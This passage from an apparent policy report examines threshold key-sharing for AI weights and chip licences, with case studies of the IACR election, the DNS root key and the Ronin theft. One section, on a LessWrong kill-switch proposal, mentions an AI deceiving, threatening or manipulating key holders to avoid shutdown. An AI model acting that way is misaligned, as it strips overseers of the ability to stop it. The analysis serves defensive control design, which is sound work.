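| What a chip stores | Nine public keys and a threshold | One public key |
| How the others drop a state | They change the list on every chip | They redistribute the shares, and at least four of the eight erase their old ones |
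| What six old shares or keys can do | Nothing, if the new list no longer accepts enough of them | Sign valid licences for as long as the chips accept the key |
| Whom the group must trust | Whoever can change the list | The states that promise to erase |
| Whether the chip can tell who signed | Yes | Not from an ordinary joint signature |

If the states can update the chips, a list of separate public keys makes removal much easier. But Petrie's chips have their public keys wired in permanently, to prevent anyone from setting them wrongly by accident or on purpose. With nine separate keys, a departed state would stay on the list for the life of the chip. A shared key would be better for these chips, because the states can redistribute its shares without changing the chips.

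Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. The states could use the same method to leave a former member out of later batches. Older chips would still accept the old key, and Petrie notes that new AI chips take years to replace older ones.

### Who may change the list

A list that anyone can edit gives no protection, so a rule must limit who can edit it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would enforce rules agreed between states. The states would change the rules by issuing a software or firmware update signed by either certain key states or a large majority of all participants. This would make it hard for even a powerful state to abandon the agreement alone, although a state that manufactures chips could gradually leave by making new chips without the device.

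The threshold for changing the list can't safely be lower than the threshold for running the chips. If running them takes six signatures and changing the list takes only five, then five states can rewrite the rule so that five signatures are enough to run the chips.

Even a threshold of six doesn't fully protect minorities. Six states could expel the other three and set the new rule at four of six. If two of the six later changed their minds, they couldn't stop the chips. Under the original rule, those two and the three expelled states could have stopped them with five refusals, one more than needed.

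Requiring eight signatures for a change would protect minorities better, but a state facing expulsion could then stay on the list with only one ally. After two states departed silently, the other seven could never remove them. The right to change the list has its own access structure, which silent departures restrict just as they restrict access to a key. With a threshold of six, the group must update its list before a fourth state falls silent.

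### Offline chips and unexpired licences

An offline chip doesn't receive the new list, so it still accepts the departed state's signature. That state and any five of the remaining eight can therefore license the chip. There are 56 such groups, the same number that could use a departed state's unerased share to decrypt the weights. Once updated, the chip rejects the departed state's signature, but no update can erase a share that the state has kept.

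The owner of a chip may prefer the old list and try to reinstall it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests combining rollback protection, which makes a chip reject earlier firmware versions, with firmware that specifies what the chip may do. Rollback protection doesn't help if the owner never installs the update, so the remaining states can license only chips that prove they have the current list. If at least four of the eight insist on this, the departed state can't collect six signatures, and the outdated chips eventually stop.

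The chips may not stop soon, because a chip keeps running on a licence it has already accepted, even if every state that signed it has since withdrawn. The nonce prevents the owner from using that licence again, but doesn't cancel the time left on it. Petrie recommends making licences last long enough, for example days, to restore a broken connection. If they last three days, four states that refuse to renew may have to wait three days for the chips to stop. Licences of an hour would shorten the wait, but a short network failure could then shut down legitimate work.

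The allowance also counts operations instead of hours, so an owner could save it for later by leaving a chip switched on but idle, or could collect several licences before an expected departure. The signers would have to limit how much allowance they grant at once. Even a brief power cut would erase any stockpile, because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip switches on. The chips could not work again until they received new licences.

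Waiting days would be far too slow in some emergencies. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must pause an AI agent's suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. A group that expected such emergencies would also need a faster switch, with expiring licences as a backup in case someone disconnected the switch.

### Destroying the key

Custodians can make a refusal permanent by destroying their shares. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a shutdown method based on this. The AI would be trained and run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Custodians would hold shares of the key, and a quorum would have to take part whenever anyone sent the AI readable information or received any from it. The key would be assembled only inside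 a program disguised so thoroughly that nobody could extract it.

If the custodians saw the AI behaving badly, they would destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible. The computers could go on calculating, but the AI could no longer exchange readable information with the outside world.

In a 6-of-9 scheme, four custodians could stop the AI by destroying their shares. They could also stop it by refusing to take part, since every exchange needs a quorum. If they destroy their shares, nobody can later threaten or persuade them into helping, but they also can't reverse the shutdown if it was a false alarm. Petrie treats the loss of every licensing key as an attack, because it would disable the chips for good, and recommends keeping backups in several places. Backups would defeat the LessWrong proposal, because a custodian who destroyed one copy of a share could still use another.

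The number of shares the remaining states must destroy depends on what a departing state does with its own. If one state leaves and keeps its share, the other eight must destroy four of theirs, because destroying only three would leave five, and the departed state holds a sixth. If it destroyed its share on leaving, the others need to destroy only three. If it published its share, they must again destroy four, because nobody can be sure of destroying every copy of the published share.

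Commenters on the post argued that encryption wasn't the weak point. People have to read the AI's output to notice bad behaviour, and the AI could deceive or manipulate them. One commenter suggested that a physical switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would achieve nearly the same thing. The AI might also exploit a hardware flaw, threaten enough key holders, or seem so helpful that people came to depend on it.

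The post's author agreed that people were the weakest link and called the scheme a marginal improvement on a physical switch. The author's best reply was that a thief could run a stolen ordinary model elsewhere, beyond the reach of any switch in the original server room, but could not use a stolen copy of the encrypted model without the key. The author also conceded that the calculations would take an enormous amount of computing power and that sending every question and answer through a quorum would be a bottleneck.

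The proposal also relies on distributing the shares secretly, because an AI can't easily threaten custodians whom it can't identify. But secrecy makes it harder to replace them. If nobody knows who the custodians are, nobody may notice when one dies or loses a share. In a 6-of-9 scheme, the fourth such loss would accidentally shut the AI down permanently.

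## How do real custodians and collusion change the result?

A lost share has the same effect as a silent departure, as the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) discovered in November 2025. The IACR runs the leading academic conferences in cryptography, and its members elect their officers with Helios, an online system that encrypts every ballot. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that three trustees each held part of the key, and that all three parts were needed to decrypt the result.

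### One lost key out of three

Voting for three directors and four officers of the IACR ran from 17 October to 16 November. Two trustees then uploaded their parts of the decryption. The third had irretrievably lost a private key, which the IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the tally, so the IACR declared the election void.

In a 3-of-3 scheme, any one custodian can block decryption by withholding a share. The other two custodians could not compute the missing share, or lower the threshold without it. Members had encrypted their ballots for the old key, so they had to vote again.

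In *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) quotes the IACR's explanation that it required all three trustees so that no two could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. For the rerun, from 21 November to 20 December, the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and promised clearer written procedures. Two trustees could now collude in the way the first rule had prevented, a possibility one of Schneier's readers raised. Moti Yung, the trustee who had lost the key, resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

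The trade can be put into numbers. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key and a 5% chance of being willing to collude, independently of the others. These percentages are only for illustration:

| Rule | Chance that too few keys survive | Chance that enough trustees would collude |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes a lost election about 50 times less likely and a successful conspiracy 58 times more likely. A 3-of-5 scheme, which another of Schneier's readers proposed, makes both less likely than 2-of-3 does, but it requires two more trustees.

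The software may have limited the choice of threshold. In the podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025), the speakers said that Helios did not yet support thresholds such as 2-of-3. Bernhard, who works on voting systems, was fairly sure that modified versions did.

The table also assumes that the trustees have no connection to one another. Minutes of an October board meeting list Yung, the outgoing trustee, as a director and Abdalla, the replacement, as president (IACR, 2025). Serving together on a small board is a connection that the table leaves out, though it is not evidence of bad faith.

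### The internet's root key

A much older arrangement protects the single key for the internet's root zone, the master list of domains such as .com and .uk. When a computer looks up a web address, it can check a chain of digital signatures that starts from this key. An affiliate of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, operates the key and publishes its procedures through IANA.

According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the secure device that holds the signing key works only if three of seven "crypto officers" take part. If every such device failed, five of a separate group of seven "recovery key share holders" could rebuild a storage master key, which decrypts the backups. The master key is a wrapping key in the sense used earlier. The encrypted backups stay in the operator's safes, so five holders who met in secret could rebuild the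 master key but would have no backups to decrypt with it.

The officers and the share holders are volunteers from the technical community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) specifies that they are not affiliated with ICANN and have no contract requiring them to do the job. It also describes how the operator replaces members of each group, using a different method for each.

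Each officer keeps a physical key rather than a share. The key opens a deposit box in one of the operator's safes, and the credentials are inside the box. When an officer resigns, the operator changes the lock and gives the successor new keys, so the old key and any copies no longer work. Removing an officer is easy because a device enforces the permission, as a chip does with its list of accepted signatures.

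A recovery share holder does take the share away, on a smartcard in a sealed, tamper-evident bag, and keeps it in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar. When that person leaves, the handover goes like this:

1. The leaver brings the sealed bag to a meeting.
2. Two officials check its serial number and pass it to the successor.
3. The successor checks that nobody has tampered with the bag.

The successor gets the leaver's own share, and the other six holders keep theirs. The storage master key doesn't change and nobody erases anything.

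An intact seal can take the place of erasure because it is evidence that the holder never saw the share and that no copy exists. A custodian who has seen a share can't prove that they have forgotten it. The seal is only as reliable as the bag, and a capable intelligence service might have years in which to open one and reseal it. IANA's procedure recommends a new bag if the old one shows wear or has a known weakness. If a holder becomes unavailable and the returned bag lacks good evidence of where it has been, the operator should treat the share as compromised.

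Issuing new shares takes far more work than handing over an old one, which helps explain why handover is the normal method. To issue new shares, the operator must generate a new storage master key and install it in every device, with all seven holders present. According to IANA's attendance list, handing over a sealed share takes at least four people, while recovering the set takes sixteen. The seven holders are volunteers, and the operator can't compel any of them to attend.

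The arrangement has kept working. ICANN appointed eight new community representatives in November 2025, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025), and staff and volunteers completed a signing ceremony in Virginia on 30 April 2026 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, 2026). The signing key can also change. It was first replaced in 2018, and the next replacement is scheduled for 11 October 2026, according to ICANN's proposal for a later change of algorithm (2026).

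But the volunteers can't stop the operator. The signatures they help produce expire after 21 days, and software that checks them would start rejecting the root zone's keys if new ones didn't arrive. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff therefore film the event and drill open the deposit boxes if the officers can't attend in time. If the signing key is lost and the recovery share holders are unavailable, the operator generates a temporary key and publishes it for everyone to adopt.

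If five of the seven officers were absent, the staff would break in on film and the signature would go ahead late, even though the threshold on paper would block it. That is sensible for a service the whole internet uses, where an outage is the main danger and misuse would be hard to hide. A similar clause in a treaty on model weights would let the host open the model without the other states, and the host could copy it before they watched the film.

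### A permission nobody withdrew

The Ronin theft of March 2022 shows what happens when a custodian stops helping but keeps its authority. Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game, *Axie Infinity*. A bridge held assets that users had moved over from Ethereum and released them when five of nine validators signed a withdrawal. Each validator had its own signing key, so this was a 5-of-9 rule without a shared secret.

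Sky Mavis ran four of Ronin's nine validators. In November 2021, when it had too many users to handle, it asked Axie DAO, which ran a fifth validator, for help distributing free transactions. Axie DAO put Sky Mavis on a list of parties allowed to obtain its signature. The arrangement ended in December, but Ronin admitted in its *Community Alert* (2022) that nobody revoked the access.

Ronin's *Back to Building*, a later account, traces the break-in to a targeted phishing attack on one Sky Mavis employee. From there the attackers reached the company's four validators, and they used the free-transaction server to get Axie DAO's signature. On 23 March, in two transactions, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, after a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, hackers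 linked to North Korea.

Ronin's alert gives two accounts of how the attackers got the fifth signature. It lists Axie DAO's private key among five that they hacked, but elsewhere it describes them obtaining the signature through the server. If the second account is right, they may never have held the key. A custodian can keep a share secret and still lose control of it through a service that uses it on request.

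Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five signatures to eight, replaced its own validators and began recruiting more, aiming for 21 within three months. Ronin only had to change its rule for checking signatures, whereas raising the threshold of a shared secret would have required changing the secret.

Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck. With the higher threshold of eight out of nine, any two validators that fail at the same time can halt withdrawals.

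### How likely is it that enough custodians collude?

IANA estimates in its practice statement that if 5% of its trusted staff and volunteers are dishonest, the chance of finding a group that could work together to misuse the key is less than one in a million.

A rough reconstruction gives a similar figure. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is 0.38%, which is not very reassuring. But the group also needs a ceremony administrator, a witness and a controller for each of two safes. With two people in each of these roles, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 9.75% per role. Multiplying everything together gives

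0.0038 × 0.0975⁴ ≈ 0.00000034,

or about one in three million. Most of the protection comes from requiring several roles at once, not from the officers' quorum. With four administrators and four witnesses to choose from, which IANA's 2022 procedure prefers across its two sites, the figure rises to 1.2 in a million if all of them can serve at the same site. Spare staff make the system more reliable and give a conspirator more people to recruit.

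The same arithmetic applies to former custodians whose shares still work. Take the 6-of-9 reading of Forethought's plan, and suppose that an attacker eventually compromises each holder with probability 0.2. That is about what a risk of 2.2% a year adds up to over ten years. The chance of getting at least six shares out of n is

P = Σ C(n, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k from 6 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders from n. For nine holders, P is 0.31%. Now suppose that four of the original states leave, one after another, and each successor gets a new point on the old polynomial. There are then thirteen working shares, any six of which recover the key, and P is 3.0%. The official scheme is still 6-of-9, but the chance of a breach has risen almost tenfold.

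Other ways of replacing the four states do better:

| How the four successors got their shares | Chance that an attacker can recover the key |
|---|---|
| Nobody has left | 0.31% |
| All shares reissued at each departure | 0.85% |
| Each successor took over the leaver's own share | 1.4% |
| Each successor got a new point on the old polynomial | 3.0% |

The third row is IANA's method without the sealed bag. There are still only nine different shares, but an attacker has two chances to get each of four of them. In the second row, the attacker needs six shares from the same issue, because shares from different issues don't combine.

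The 0.85% assumes that every compromised state kept all its old shares, because a group can't rely on custodians who were dishonest all along to erase them. Erasure by the honest states doesn't lower the chance, because the attacker never reaches their shares. If a thief arrives after everyone has erased their old shares, only the nine current shares are left to steal, and the chance is back to 0.31%.

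### When custodians fail together

All these figures multiply probabilities as if each custodian's failure had nothing to do with the others'. Ronin shows how far wrong that can be. With the same 0.2 for each separate target, the chance of obtaining five signatures depends on what counts as separate:

| What the calculation assumes about Ronin | Chance of obtaining five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine independent validators | 2.0% |
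| Sky Mavis's four validators fall together | 13.5% |
| They fall together, and Axie DAO's signature comes with them | 20.0% |

In the last row, the scheme is almost exactly as secure as Sky Mavis itself, because the attacker doesn't need the other four validators. The small number of validators was only part of the problem, though Ronin called it the root cause in an update two days after announcing the theft. Nine separately run validators with no shared permissions would have been much harder to attack.

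An unlikely failure that affects every custodian can also account for most of the risk. Suppose the nine states all keep their shares in the same model of security device, and there is a 5% chance that a flaw in it exposes all nine at once. If each state's total risk is still 20%, the chance that an attacker gets six shares is 5.1%, compared with 0.31% if the states' risks were independent. An auditor who examined the states one at a time could not tell the two cases apart, because each state's risk is the same in both.

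Shares therefore count as separate only if no single failure, order or bribe can affect several of them. Custodians may share a supplier or an employer. A court or security service can also require a custodian to hand over a share secretly. Suppose a developer gives one share to each of nine companies, three in each of three countries, and any six shares recover the key. Any two governments can then obtain the key by compelling their own companies. If each government independently has a 0.2 probability of compelling its companies, the chance that at least two do is 10.4%. Raising the threshold to seven would require shares from all three countries and cut the chance of the governments obtaining the key to 0.8%. But the companies in any one country, or their government, could then block access by withholding their three shares.

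The nine founding members in Forethought's plan are not fully independent, because five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement. If those five states' shares were compromised together with probability 0.2, the attacker would then need only one share from the other four, and the chance of a breach would be 11.8%. The true figure could lie anywhere in a wide range, because treating close allies as a single target overstates the risk and treating them as independent understates it.

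Counting the fewest organisations that can assemble a quorum together is more useful than counting shares. At Ronin that number was one. For the root zone it is also one in an emergency, since the operator may drill open the boxes. For the nine states it is formally six, or two if the Five Eyes members act as a bloc. Drafters can raise the number by choosing custodians who would find it hard to cooperate, as in Simmons's example of a treaty that needs two Americans and two Russians.

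Departures make this harder to judge. A former official may join another custodian's staff, or a company that holds a share may buy a company that used to hold one. Neither event changes the list of shares, so a group that reviews only the list will miss such changes. Ronin failed in this way. Its validators were the same in March as before November, but one had come under another's control.

### Tracing a custodian who sells a share

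Fewer custodians than the threshold can't recover the secret, but they can sell their shares. Traceable secret sharing, which Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced in 2021, aims to identify the sellers. It assumes that they hide their shares inside a program and sell that, because the bare shares would reveal who sold them. When the buyer enters the missing shares, the program returns the secret.

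The running 3-of-5 example shows how an investigator can look inside such a program without opening it. Suppose custodians 4 and 5 sell one that contains their shares, 28 and 20. The investigator borrows custodian 1's share, 14, and enters it. The program computes

12·14 + 19·28 + 1·20 = 720, which is 7 modulo 31.

The investigator then enters 15 instead of 14 and gets 19. Raising the input by 1 has raised the answer by 12. That number is the multiplier for custodian 1, and it depends on who else is taking part. If the hidden shares belong to custodians a and b, it equals ab / ((a − 1)(b − 1)) modulo 31:

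| Hidden shares | Change in the answer |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 13 |
| 2 and 5 | 18 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 5 | 29 |
| 4 and 5 | 12 |

Each pair gives a different number, so two questions are enough to identify the sellers.

This simple version would not convince a court, because everyone knows that custodian 5's point is 5. An enemy who knew the secret could write a program that used points 4 and 5 with invented shares to frame two honest custodians. In 2024, Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem published a version for Shamir's scheme in which each custodian gets a random point and keeps it private, so a share is two numbers instead of one. Tests at two different inputs still give an investigator enough equations to solve for two unknown points, but an outsider can no longer guess which points to fake.

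The threat of exposure should discourage a custodian who has a reputation or a deposit to lose. It does not deter a group that reaches the threshold, because the group can recover the secret and sell that. The secret is the same whoever recovers it, so it cannot be used to identify the sellers. The threat also does not deter colluders who want the model for themselves and never offer anyone a program.

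Sellers can also make the program harder to test by including a copy of the encrypted weights. The program can then try each answer on the weights and return nothing if it fails to decrypt them. It would ignore the 15, and the investigator would have no second answer to compare.

A successful trace shows which share leaked, but not how it leaked or who was responsible. Custodian 5 may have sold it, lost it to a burglar or surrendered it under a court order. If one holder passed the share to the next in a sealed bag, as at the root zone, the trace can't distinguish between them. Someone must also be able to impose the penalty. A company can sue a trustee, but the members of a treaty have few ways to punish a state that has already left, whose share is the one they have most reason to worry about.

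### What AI developers have published

OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) that several people must approve access to storage containing model weights in its research environment, and that permissions for sensitive resources expire after a set time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than a hundred security controls.

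These are permissions that software checks rather than shares of a key, so the company can remove an employee by closing an account, without issuing anything new to the others. Expiry dates would also have limited the damage at Ronin, where a permission meant for a few weeks was still active three months after anyone needed it.

A two-person rule gives less protection as more people are allowed to approve access. If 1% of employees would misuse the weights and ten can approve access, the chance that at least two of the ten are dishonest is 0.4%. With fifty approvers, it is 8.9%. The real risk is lower because two dishonest approvers would still have to find each other, but the comparison is a reason to keep the list of approvers short.

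All the approvers also work for the same company, so they count as only one organisation. The rule can stop a lone insider or a thief with one stolen password, but not the company's leadership, which appoints the approvers and controls the software, or a government that gives the company an order.

No frontier developer appears to have publicly disclosed an arrangement in which outsiders hold shares of a key to its weights, though some may have reasons to keep one confidential. In the nearest published design, OPAQUE's manifest, the party that releases the key holds all of it.

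Outsiders would also need a way to check the promise. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) find that developers' voluntary security commitments are inconsistent. The strictest system they outline would be mandatory, with audits, in-person inspections and government attempts to break in. Inspectors with those powers could at least look for a second copy of the weights, which the developer could use without asking any custodian.
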